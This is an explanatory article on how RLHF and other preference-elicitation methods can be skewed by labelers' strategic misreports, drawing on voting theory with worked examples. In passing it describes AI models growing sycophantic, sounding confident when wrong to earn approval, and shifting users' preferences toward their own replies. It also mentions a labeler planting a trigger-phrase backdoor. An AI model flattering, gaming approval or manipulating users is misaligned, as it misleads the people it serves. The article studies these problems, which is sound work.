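# Strategic and manipulated answers in AI preference elicitation

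## How do AI systems ask people what they want, and how can the answers mislead?

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone wants, through questions, comparisons, ratings or observed choices, so that a system can act on it. Pollsters and economists did this long before AI developers. Developers took it up because nobody can write rules that tell a machine what makes a reply tactful or how much warning is enough, but almost anyone can pick the better of two replies. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a core reason comparison data works so well is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

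The respondent is the one who answers the questions, usually a user, a paid labeler or a voter, but sometimes another AI system. Because the answers affect how the system behaves, respondents who care about its behavior may have a reason to distort them. The system can also influence the answers, since it chooses the questions and writes the material that people judge.

### Where the answers come from

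The best-documented method is to pay people to compare outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, after a screening test, to rank its models' outputs. A contractor ranked between four and nine replies to one prompt, which gave a comparison for every pair of replies, or six comparisons from four replies and 36 from nine. Customers had written many of the prompts, and the contractors, who worked under written instructions, had to guess what each prompt's writer wanted. Lambert lists as an open question whether such workers follow the instructions or their own values.

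Feedback collected inside a product costs much less. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training signal. The company also looks at thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage patterns when it tests a new model on a small number of users. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but OpenAI found that such feedback can favor agreeable replies. This is one way a model can develop sycophancy, the tendency to endorse the user's view when the user needs correcting.

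An assistant can also ask the user directly, for example, "Do you want the short version or the full one?" The answer comes from one person and affects the assistant's next reply rather than a future model.

The website Arena collects preferences through public votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and picks one, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the votes feed public leaderboards, and the company passes some of the feedback to model developers. The company, writing as LMArena, counted tens of millions of these contests across more than 400 models and said the votes had already changed how labs train models and which ones they release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab uses the leaderboard and that the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100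 million in annualized revenue. Because the rankings get so much attention, some voters may care which model wins.

Last, a system can learn from people's behavior without their knowing it. Lambert mentions time spent on a page, a closed tab and a question typed twice. The idea comes from the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers goals from behavior. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) identifies this theory as the root of the whole approach. But behavior can mislead. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, gives the example of a smart pantry that observes someone taking Doritos whenever they are available and infers that the person likes them. The person may well prefer healthier food but eat whatever is within reach.

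An AI model can replace the human in any of the comparison channels. According to Lambert, academic researchers find AI-generated comparisons about as useful for training as human ones, but the leading labs still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a model on people's comparisons between outputs. It trains the model towards outputs that people prefer, or that a function fitted to their comparisons scores highly. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside imitation of worked examples and practice on tasks with checkable answers. The method Ouyang and colleagues used to train InstructGPT is still the textbook version.

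They began with a language model that had learned to imitate replies written by their labelers. Next they collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts and fitted a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, predicting how much people will like the reply. The link between those numbers and the recorded choices is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(a) and r(b) for the scores of replies a and b. Then

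P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Suppose a user asks whether two painkillers are safe together. Reply a answers and adds a warning, while reply b answers in one line. If their scores are r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1, the predicted chance that a labeler picks reply a is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of two gives 88%.

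Fitting works in the opposite direction, from recorded choices to scores. The computer starts with rough scores and adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. If the model predicts a 73% chance that the cautious reply will be chosen, a label for that reply adds a penalty of 0.31, and a label for the blunt one adds 1.31. Each label shifts the gap between the two scores in proportion to the probability the model assigned to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 for the expected label and 0.73 for the surprising one. A surprising label therefore shifts the gap nearly three times as much as an expected one, and the shifts balance when 73 labels in 100 favor the cautious reply.

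Each reply gets one score, however many people did the labeling. If 60 labelers firmly want the warning and 40 firmly do not, the fitted gap between the two replies' scores is log(60/40), about 0.4. A hundred people who all lean slightly towards the warning would produce the same gap. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the formula treats the considerable remaining disagreement as noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats Bradley-Terry as a local approximation to a complex feedback process that leaves the scores underdetermined where data are thin.

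An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a procedure that combines many people's comparisons into one scoring is a voting rule, even if its designers don't think of it as one. They liken RLHF to the Borda count, in which an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Voting theory, though developed for elections, is therefore relevant to training chatbots.

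The last step optimizes the policy, which is the language model treated as a rule for choosing replies. The model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because the scores only approximate human judgment and a model optimized hard enough will find replies that score well but help no one. This step uses no human labels. Any distortion in the earlier comparisons is already part of the reward, so the algorithm optimizes for it too. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the new model's outputs and repeat the process, so the optimized policy changes what people judge next.

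Ouyang and colleagues describe the resulting model as aligned to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers.

### When a false answer pays

In a simple example of these incentives, five colleagues at a clinic share one assistant and have to choose how cautious it should be, on a scale from 0 (answers anything, never warns) to 10 (hedges or declines at the first hint of risk). Their ideal settings are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and Dana is the one who prefers 7. The clinic asks each of them for a number and uses the average as the setting.

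A person's utility is a number for how good an outcome is to that person. Here it is minus the distance between the dial and the person's ideal setting. Social welfare is the sum or average of everyone's true utilities. A mechanism is a rule that turns reports into an outcome, and sometimes into payments as well. Averaging the reports is one mechanism, and the RLHF pipeline is another. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these definitions directly. In its model, a labeler's utility is the final policy's expected reward under that labeler's true reward function, and social welfare is the average utility across labelers.

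If everyone at the clinic answers honestly, the dial goes to 4.8, which is 2.2 short of what Dana wants. If she reports 10 instead of 7, it goes to 5.4, which is 1.6 short, so lying gains her 0.6. Average utility across the group falls from −1.44 to −1.48, a small loss, though it could be larger in other cases. An and Du call the most a participant could gain by misreporting their regret. Dana can't report more than 10 because the dial stops there, so her regret under averaging is 0.6.

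A mechanism is strategyproof if no respondent can ever gain this way. For each respondent, each possible lie and each set of reports from the others, the truth must do at least as well:

utility(truth, others' reports) ≥ utility(lie, others' reports)

Averaging is not strategyproof, as Dana's example shows. A dial fixed at 5 is strategyproof, because reports have no effect on it. Strategyproofness is easy to achieve by ignoring reports, but theorems from the 1970s show how hard it is to achieve otherwise. "Incentive compatible" is a broader term for any mechanism under which truthful reporting is a best choice, either always (which is strategyproofness) or under stated assumptions about the others, such as that they are also honest.

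### Five ways to arrive at a 10

Suppose the clinic's log shows that somebody entered a 10. The number alone does not reveal why.

Someone who moves a slider to the "most cautious" end may want the most cautious assistant available, or may be answering carelessly because the question came fortieth in a long form. Casper and colleagues attribute careless errors to limited time, attention and care, and add that paying annotators per example rewards cutting corners. Collecting more answers helps if the errors fall on both sides of the truth, but sometimes they lean the same way. Casper and colleagues note that when annotators must pick text that satisfies certain constraints, they can drift together towards evasive replies.

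A strategic answer misstates the respondent's true preference to change the outcome in their favor. For example, Dana wants 7 but enters 10. Asking her again does not help, because she will exaggerate in the same direction every time, but a different rule for combining the numbers might. Misreporting is also distinct from error in the formal theory. In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, a truthful labeler still sometimes picks the lower-scoring reply, as Bradley-Terry predicts, while a strategic labeler chooses as if she had a different reward function.

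A malicious answer aims to damage the system. For example, a former employee with a working login might want to make the assistant so timid that the clinic abandons it. No mechanism designer wants to count his satisfaction as part of social welfare, and offering him better settings won't make him honest, even though a theorist could call him strategic with an unusual utility function. Casper and colleagues describe a worse version, in which a labeler plants a hidden backdoor in the model by preferring harmful behavior whenever a trigger phrase appears. In 2023, they thought it unclear how feasible this was. Research on hostile feedback typically assumes that some fraction of the data is corrupt and tries to limit the damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their work from this research because their labelers want something from the outcome and will respond to incentives.

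An influenced answer is one that the system's question, display or earlier output has changed. For example, an assistant might describe a fatal drug interaction just before asking a user how cautious it should be, and she then enters 10. Her answer is sincere, so rewarding honesty would not change it, and if everyone saw the same story, collecting more answers would only repeat the effect. Any remedy would have to come from changing the question. Small details can also influence answers. Lambert writes that users may judge a reasoning model less intelligent if it replies too fast. Casper and colleagues raise a larger worry, that models trained on approval learn to sound confident when they are wrong and get better ratings as a result. But influence does not always make an answer worse. If the drug interaction was real and the user had not known about it, her 10 may be better informed than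 the 7 she would have entered an hour earlier.

Two literatures use the word "manipulation" in opposite ways. In social choice theory, the study of voting and collective decisions, the manipulator is a voter who misreports their preferences, and Kleine Buening and colleagues write in this sense of labelers who manipulate their feedback. In AI safety, the manipulator is usually the system and the target is a human, as when Casper and colleagues discuss models that imitate people's manipulative tactics. Below, a "strategic answer" or "misreport" is a respondent's manipulation in the first sense, and an "influenced answer" is one that the system has affected.

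### What someone says and what someone wants

A strategic answer changes only what Dana says. She wants 7 before she enters 10, and she wants 7 afterwards. Influence can reach further.

Suppose an assistant asks a user, "Shall I stop bothering you with warnings?" She says yes, and it records her preference for warnings as 3. Her actual preference is still 7, and within a week she misses the warnings. The system is aiming for the wrong number because of an ordinary measurement error, which a more neutral question would probably reveal.

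Suppose nobody asks her anything for six months while she works with an assistant set at 3, and she stops expecting warnings. When the clinic finally asks, she sincerely says 3. Her answer matches her preference, so rewording the question won't reveal an error. Yet the system helped to produce that preference, and whether 3 is the right target depends on how she came to prefer it. If she learned that most of the warnings were empty, 3 looks like her considered view, but if she just never saw the cases where a warning would have mattered, her earlier 7 may still be the better target. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning developed around fixed rewards, whereas human preferences change with experience, and some behavioral economists doubt that people have a settled preference before anyone asks.

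A system trained on approval can get a good rating from Dana either by fitting its replies to what she wants or by moving what she wants closer to the replies it already gives, and the rating alone doesn't show which happened.

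## When does a respondent gain by misreporting?

Dana gained by exaggerating because the clinic averaged the numbers. Labelers in RLHF choose between replies instead of entering numbers, so it is less obvious that lying could help them. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that it can, using an example small enough to check by hand.

### Two labelers, two replies

The training method in the example represents each reply by two numbers, called features, and each labeler by two weights, which measure how much the labeler values each feature. A labeler's utility from a reply is the sum of the two features, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose the features are clarity and caution. Ana cares only about clarity, so her weights are (1, 0), and Ben cares only about caution, so his are (0, 1). Reply a has features (1/2, 1/2) and reply b has (3/4, 0).

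The method, called Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each labeler's weights from that person's comparisons and picks the policy with the highest total utility. It uses low estimates where data are limited, but the example assumes enough data to recover the reported weights exactly. Ana prefers reply b, so suppose she labels as if she disliked caution, with weights (1, −1).

| | Reply a | Reply b |
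|---|---|---|
| Ana's true utility | 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2 | 1 × 3/4 + 0 × 0 = 3/4 |
| Ben's true utility | 0 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 | 0 × 3/4 + 1 × 0 = 0 |
| **True total** | **1** | **3/4** |
| Ana's utility as she reports it | 1 × 1/2 − 1 × 1/2 = 0 | 1 × 3/4 − 1 × 0 = 3/4 |
| **Total with Ana's false report** | **0 + 1/2 = 1/2** | **3/4 + 0 = 3/4** |

If Ana and Ben both answer honestly, reply a wins by 1 to 3/4 in total reported utility. If Ana lies, reply b wins by 3/4 to 1/2. Her true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while Ben's falls from 1/2 to 0. Their true total therefore falls from 1 to 3/4, and their average from 1/2 to 3/8.

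Ana lied about a feature that doesn't matter to her. Limiting the size of reports would not have stopped her either. If the squares of each labeler's weights had to sum to at most 1, she could report (0.45, −0.89), and reply b would still win by 0.34 to 0.28.

A method that maximizes the worst-off labeler's reward can be manipulated in the same way. MaxMin-RLHF picks the policy whose least satisfied labeler does best. Suppose Ben's weights are (1/2, 1/2). Reply a gives both labelers 1/2, while reply b gives Ana 3/4 and Ben 3/8, so honest reports select reply a. If Ana again claims (1, −1), reply a appears to give her 0, and the method switches to reply b. Ben drops to 3/8 and is now the worst-off labeler. The true total rises from 1 to 9/8, so a profitable lie does not always make the group worse off on average.

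Misreporting can also make the group far worse off. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a single strategic labeler can make the policy from Pessimistic Social Welfare almost arbitrarily bad. In their construction with eleven labelers, ten care only about accuracy and the eleventh cares only about humor, each with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about a third feature, say British spelling. Reply a scores 0.99 on accuracy and 0 on the rest. Reply b scores 0 on accuracy, 0.1 on humor and 0.995 on spelling. If everyone reports honestly, reply a wins by 9.9 to 0.1. But if the eleventh labeler claims to care only about spelling, with a weight of 10, reply b wins by 9.95 to 9.9. That labeler gains 0.1, while the true total falls from 9.9 to 0.1. If reply b had even less humor, the true total would fall closer to zero.

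This lie works only if the report is as strong as those of the other ten combined. A labeler who only makes comparisons can produce such a report by always choosing the same way, because a Bradley-Terry model fits a very large utility gap to choices that never vary. Capping every weight at 1 would stop him but not Ana.

### Why no voting rule is safe

These lies exploit particular formulas, but changing the formula does not always remove the incentive to lie. Gibbard (1973) proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved the same result independently. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that collect a ranking from each voter and pick one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win under such a rule, then either one voter is a dictator, who always gets their first choice, or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting.

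A short proof for two voters and three options uses menus. When Ana's ballot is fixed, Ben's menu is the set of options he could make win by changing his own ballot. Under a strategyproof rule, he must always get his favorite option on that menu, since otherwise he would submit a different ballot. It is also fairly easy to show that an option wins if both voters rank it first, and that Ben's menu depends only on Ana's first choice.

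Suppose Ana ranks x first. Then x is on Ben's menu, because he can rank it first too. Now suppose the menu also contains y but not z. Let Ana's true ranking be x, z, y and Ben's be z, y, x. Ben gets y, the better of his two available options. But if Ana had falsely ranked z first, z would have won, and she prefers z to y. A strategyproof rule therefore can't produce such a menu, so Ben's menu must contain either x alone or all three options.

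Ana is a dictator if the menu is always just her first choice, and Ben is a dictator if it always contains everything. Mixing the two rules gives Ana a reason to misreport. Suppose Ben can choose only x when Ana ranks x first, but can choose anything when she ranks y first. If her true ranking is y, x, z and Ben wants z, she can claim x is her favorite and get x instead of z.

The proof assumes that voters may have any ranking. If some rankings never occur, the proof can fail, and rules based on the median rely on this to be strategyproof. The theorem also doesn't cover choices between two options, where a majority vote is strategyproof. A single RLHF comparison looks like such a choice, but its label helps set the scores of many replies, so the exception doesn't extend to the whole system.

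Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so a theorem about rules without chance does not quite cover them. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, extended the theorem to lotteries. He gave three examples of strategyproof lotteries. One draws a ballot at random and adopts its first choice. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. The third flips a coin to decide which of those two methods to use. He called all three unattractive, then proved that every strategyproof rule for ranked ballots is much like them, a random mixture of rules under which only one voter has any influence and rules under which only two fixed options can win. If there are at least three options and the rule must never pick one that everyone ranks below some other option, then the rule has to choose a voter at random and adopt that voter's first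 choice.

The proof of the lottery theorem begins with a small change to a ballot. Suppose a voter swaps two neighboring options in her ranking, and this raises the total probability of the options above them. A voter who cared enormously about getting one of those top options, and hardly at all about which one, would make the swap even if it misstated her preferences. A strategyproof rule must let a swap move probability only between the two swapped options, and never away from the one that moved up. The rules that satisfy this condition are the mixtures Gibbard described.

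In *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, Gibbard (1978) then dropped the requirement that voters submit rankings. The result holds for any finite set of possible answers, which would include star ratings, thumbs up or down, or a batch of comparisons.

### What honesty costs in RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues used these theorems to show what is lost when training is strategyproof. They turned an election into a training problem with one prompt, where each candidate is a possible reply. Each reply has its own feature, so a labeler's weights can express any ranking. Each voter becomes a labeler with a utility of 1 for their favorite reply, just under 1 for their second choice and nearly 0 for the others, in ballot order. The trained policy's reply is the election winner. A training method that no labeler could game would therefore be a voting rule that no voter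 could game, so it would have to be a dictatorship, a choice between two fixed options or a lottery over such rules.

Suppose five labelers train a model and one of them is the dictator, meaning that only her preferences count. The other four rank her favorite reply last and share a favorite that she ranks second. Her favorite gives the group an average utility of 0.2, while theirs would give nearly 1, a shortfall of nearly 0.8. With k labelers, the shortfall approaches (k − 1)/k, and the policy achieves about 1/k of the best possible welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that every strategyproof method does at least this badly in its worst case, even with unlimited data.

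Choosing the dictator by lot does not help. Suppose each of the five has a different favorite, but all five have the same second choice, which is worth 0.99 to each. The lottery always picks somebody's favorite, which is worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to the others, for an average of about 0.2. It never picks the shared second choice, which would have averaged 0.99.

Real disagreements may be milder than the worst case. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, calculated how a lottery over dictators would have worked with real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. They proved that the lottery's losses can be unlimited when a few people care intensely and a large majority leans slightly the other way. None of their four datasets had that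 structure, and the lottery lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare. How much welfare a given group loses in exchange for honest answers therefore depends on how its members disagree, and worst-case bounds alone don't determine it.

### Ordinary RLHF as a Borda count

Pessimistic Social Welfare keeps track of who gave each answer, whereas ordinary RLHF pools the labels and fits one score per reply. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when there is "hidden context", these scores rank replies by Borda count, a voting rule that here uses the average share of comparisons a reply wins against the alternatives. Hidden context is anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeler's identity.

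The fitted scores rank replies by their actual win totals. Fitting to the labels adjusts each reply's score until its predicted wins, added up over all its rivals, match its actual wins. A reply with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so it has more predicted wins in total and therefore more actual wins.

Suppose Dana and two other labelers each rank four replies to the question about painkillers. Under the Borda count, a reply earns one point for each reply ranked below it.

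| | With warning | Short answer | Lecture | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the other two labelers | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Dana, honest | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total if Dana is honest** | **7** | **8** | **3** | **0** |
| Dana, strategic | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total if Dana is strategic** | **7** | **6** | **4** | **1** |

If Dana is honest, the short answer wins by 8 to 7. If she moves it to the bottom of her ranking, the reply with the warning wins by 7 to 6, even though both her colleagues ranked the short answer first. She falsified only two of her six comparisons, by placing the lecture and the refusal above the short answer. Neither of those replies had a chance of winning, but she could lower the short answer's score only because they were included. The choice of replies for comparison therefore matters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines the Borda count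 relative to the distribution that the comparison replies come from. An and Du point out that contributors who understand the rule can influence the outcome through the comparisons they provide as well as through their labels.

Comparisons do not record how strongly people feel, which gives some respondents a motive to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot with mostly well-off users. Most of them would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which greatly harms the few who need it. A low-income student could misreport by ranking replies that omit the grant lower than they honestly would, but the result might be better for the users as a whole.

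Misreporting can also help a majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank the colors red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins the Borda count by 7 to 6, although most people put blue first. If two of the three blue supporters ranked red last, blue would win by 6 to 5.

The Borda result assumes unlimited data, a score that can take any value for each reply, and equally frequent comparisons of every pair. It can fail under other conditions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a finding that RLHF follows the majority on each pair if only one person labels each comparison. That would change which lies work, but Gibbard's theorems still apply to a majority-based rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues base their warning about annotators' incentives on the known weakness of Borda elections,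 and did not observe anyone misreporting.

### When labels are noisy

Wojtowicz and colleagues found a more reassuring case, in which labelers never gain by lying. Their model chooses between two replies, picking each with the probability implied by the fitted scores. If training and use involve the same mix of questions, pooled RLHF has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery that draws a labeler at random for each question and follows that labeler's choice. If honest labelers also always pick the reply they prefer, a false label can only raise the probability of the reply the labeler considers worse when that question comes up.

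Dana's false label would hurt her under this lottery. The model would sometimes choose between the short answer and the lecture, and the label would make it give the lecture more often. She avoided this harm in the Borda example because only the top-scoring reply mattered. How strongly developers optimize for the highest score may therefore affect whether a respondent gains by lying.

Labelers again have an incentive to misreport if their honest labels sometimes favor the reply they like less, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Suppose the utility gap between two replies is 1 for Dana, so that her honest labels favor the one she prefers 73% of the time. If she picks it every time and supplies a fifth of the labels, the model will give that reply about 5.4 percentage points more often (27 divided by 5). If she supplies a hundredth of the labels, the increase is 0.27 points. Wojtowicz and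 colleagues proved that such exaggeration always benefits the labeler in this setting, by an amount proportional to the labeler's weight.

It is debatable whether Dana is lying. She is only being careful if the other 27% of her labels are slips, but she is overstating her preference if they reflect how mild it is. Kleine Buening and colleagues deliberately excluded correcting one's own noise from their definition of misreporting.

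### What a strategic labeler has to know

Even when a method is not strategyproof, lying may help only rarely, and a labeler may be unable to tell when it will. Suppose one of Dana's colleagues ranks the short answer first, the lecture second, the warning third and the refusal last, and the other colleague swaps the top two. If Dana is honest, the short answer wins with 7 points to the lecture's 6. If she uses the same false ranking as before, the lecture wins with 7 points to the short answer's 5, which is a worse result for her because she prefers the short answer.

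To choose well, she needs a fair idea of how her colleagues will answer and how the method combines the answers. She must also care what the final model does, as Kleine Buening and colleagues assume labelers do. The contractors who ranked replies for InstructGPT were doing a paid job under written instructions, and someone in that position may care more about finishing the batch than about how the model responds to strangers. The assumption better fits a company labeling data for its own assistant, or an activist rating replies about a political cause.

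Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that every labeler's utility is a weighted sum of known features. This doesn't weaken their lower bounds, because a method that handles more complicated preferences would still face the bad cases with simple ones. A more serious limitation is that the proof gives every reply its own feature. A real reward model scores many replies by shared traits such as length and tone, which may rule out some of the rankings the proof uses.

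### When the incentive disappears

If everyone wants the same thing and the system picks the best policy according to their reports, honest answers produce what each person wants, so no one gains by lying. Honesty is therefore incentive compatible, but the method is not strategyproof, because someone who expected careless answers from the others might exaggerate to compensate. Even noisy labels do little harm to incentives here, because a labeler who exaggerates pushes the model further towards the replies that everyone prefers.

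Having more respondents weakens the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it. When Dana entered 10 instead of 7, she raised the average of five reports by 0.6. Among 500 people, the same lie would raise it by only 0.006, which may not be worth the effort. But if 200 of the 500 prefer 7 and all enter 10, the average rises by 1.2, even though each of them has almost no reason to lie. One labeler may also have a great deal of influence over part of a large dataset, such as the answers about a rare disease, if nobody else judged replies on that topic.

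Personal settings remove the conflict more completely. If everyone at the clinic has their own assistant, Dana can enter 7 and get 7. With k = 1, the lower bound (k − 1)/k is zero, and the dictator in Gibbard's theorem is a user choosing for herself. Users may again gain by misreporting if the company pools their answers to train a shared model, or if the assistant withholds something from users who answer honestly. A user may also distort an early answer to influence later questions.

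## Can the rule for combining answers remove the incentive to misreport?

Dana gained by entering 10 because the clinic averaged the five numbers. If the clinic used the median, the middle number when all five are sorted, she would gain nothing. The five ideal settings are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so honest answers would put the dial at 5, and it would stay there if she entered 10.

### The median on a single scale

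| Dana's entry | Average of the five | Median of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (honest) | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 4 |

Averaging gives Dana a reason to exaggerate, because every point she adds to her number raises the result by a fifth of a point. The median changes only if her number crosses the middle, which is 5. Her honest 7 is already above that, so a higher number has no effect, and a number below 5 would move the dial further from what she wants. Likewise, the colleague who wants 2 can't lower the result by giving a lower number, and would raise it by going above 5. The colleague who wants 5 already has it.

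Groups can't gain by misreporting either. If 200 of 500 people prefer 7 and the median is below 7, the median would stay the same even if all 200 entered 10, because their honest answers are already above it. Only people at or below the median could raise it by changing their answers, and they don't want it to be higher.

The economist Hervé Moulin set out the theory of such rules in *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980). Preferences are single-peaked if each person has one favorite setting and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not cover preferences restricted in this way. If preferences are not single-peaked, a person can sometimes gain by misreporting under the median rule. Suppose Dana likes 7 best but prefers 4 to 5, because she thinks half-measures annoy patients without protecting them. By entering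 3 instead of 7, she could move the dial from 5 to 4.

Using the median doesn't reduce the clinic's total utility if each person's utility is minus the distance from their ideal, because the median always minimizes the total distance. Average utility is −1.40 at the median of 5, compared with −1.44 at the average of 4.8. But the median doesn't account for how strongly people feel. If each step away from 7 hurt Dana ten times as much as a step hurts anyone else, the median would still set the dial to 5, where the group's total loss would be 25, compared with 11 at 7.

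### A median for many features

Labelers in RLHF compare replies that differ in many ways at once, so there is no single scale on which to find a middle. Kleine Buening and colleagues designed a method for this case called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. Suppose k labelers each compare n pairs of replies, and d features describe each reply. The method has five steps:

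1. Fit a separate set of weights to each labeler's comparisons, choosing the weights that make those comparisons most probable.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a confidence set, a region that very probably contains the weights the labeler is answering by. The region shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). It is narrow for features that the comparisons tested well and wide for the rest.
3. Take one point from each labeler's region and find the median weight for each feature separately. Repeating this for every possible choice of points gives a set of possible medians.
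4. Score each policy by the welfare it would produce under the least favorable of those medians.
5. Choose the policy with the best score.

The method is strategyproof only if the average feature values of all possible policies fill a box, or hyperrectangle, so that developers can adjust each feature without affecting the others. This is a strong assumption. Under it, the best policy maximizes each feature whose median weight across labelers is positive and minimizes each feature whose median weight is negative. Only the sign of the median matters, so with an odd number of labelers the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

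If the method knew everyone's reported weights exactly, Ana could not gain by lying. When the median weight for a feature has the same sign as hers, the feature is already where she wants it. When the median has the opposite sign, so do the weights of at least half of the labelers, and nothing she reports can change the median's sign.

The argument fails when features trade off against each other. In Ana and Ben's example, reply a scores 1/2 on both clarity and caution, and reply b scores 3/4 on clarity and 0 on caution. In a modified version, Ana mildly likes caution and there is a third labeler, Cleo.

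| | Weight on clarity | Weight on caution |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 |
| Cleo | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Median** | **0.3** | **0.2** |

With these medians, reply a wins by 0.25 to 0.225. If Ana claims not to care about caution, the median weight on caution falls to 0, and reply b wins by 0.225 to 0.15. Her true utility rises from 0.6 to 0.75, while the group's true total falls from 1.25 to 0.975. She gave up some caution to get more clarity, which would be impossible if the two were independent.

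Real replies involve many such trade-offs. For example, a reply can't stay under fifty words and also list every side effect. The worst-case loss of (k − 1)/k for strategyproof methods also comes from a trade-off, because each reply in the proof has its own feature and more of one reply means less of another. The box assumption rules that case out, so the bound doesn't apply to the method.

With limited data, honesty is only approximately the best choice. Suppose Dana slightly likes warnings, with a weight of 0.1, and her confidence set runs from −0.2 to 0.4. The method may treat her as someone who dislikes warnings, so she has a reason to exaggerate until the whole set is above zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lie gains a labeler more than

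constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

κ (kappa) measures how badly the labeler's comparisons cover the features of the possible policies. It is large if, for example, the pairs she saw hardly ever differed in caution. The developer chooses the pairs, so the labeler can't change κ through her answers. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. Exaggeration of this kind also doesn't harm the group in the paper's model, because it only makes the direction of her preference easier to detect.

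If everyone is honest, the welfare lost compared with the best policy is at most

constant × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × C × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where C measures how badly the comparisons cover the best policy, for the labeler whose data cover it worst. The expression before the plus sign is the price of using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as labelers join. The rest is estimation error, which grows with the number of labelers unless each of them does more work. To double the number of labelers without increasing this error, a developer would need about four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

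However, the welfare lost by using the median instead of the mean does not always shrink as more labelers are added. Suppose 60% of labelers give warnings a weight of −1 and 40% give them +4. The mean is +1, so warnings benefit the group overall, but the median is −1, so the method removes them however many labelers there are. The proof treats the gap between median and mean as vanishing for any distribution without extreme outliers, which this example contradicts. The welfare guarantee is therefore reliable only when the median and mean are close.

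### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz and colleagues studied how to combine people's weights, leaving aside how to estimate them. They summarize a model by its impact vector, which is an average over all the questions the model will face. Each question contributes the difference in features between two possible replies, multiplied by how far the model's chance of picking the first reply is above one half.

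Suppose two questions are equally common. On the first, about painkillers, the long reply is 1 point less clear and 2 points more cautious than the short one, and the model picks the long one 80% of the time. A coin flip would pick it 50% of the time, so this question contributes (0.8 − 0.5) × (−1, 2) = (−0.3, 0.6). On the second, about opening hours, one reply is 1 point clearer and equally cautious, and the model picks it 90% of the time, which contributes 0.4 × (1, 0) = (0.4, 0). The impact vector is the average of the two contributions, (0.05, 0.3). Compared with a coin flip, the model's choices leave someone who cares only about clarity, with weights (1, 0), better off by 0.05, and someone who cares only about caution better off by 0.3.

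Everyone's utility is now a weighted sum of the same few numbers, which makes it easier to see what a strategyproof rule must look like. Wojtowicz and colleagues adapted an older result to show that a rule is strategyproof exactly when each person gets their favorite option from a menu that depends only on what the others report.

If the others enter 2, 4, 5 and 6 for the clinic's dial, Dana can move the median anywhere from 4 to 5. An honest 7 gets her 5, the closest she can get to 7. Under averaging, she can move the result anywhere from 3.4 to 5.4, but an honest 7 gets her only 4.8, so she has to misreport to get 5.4.

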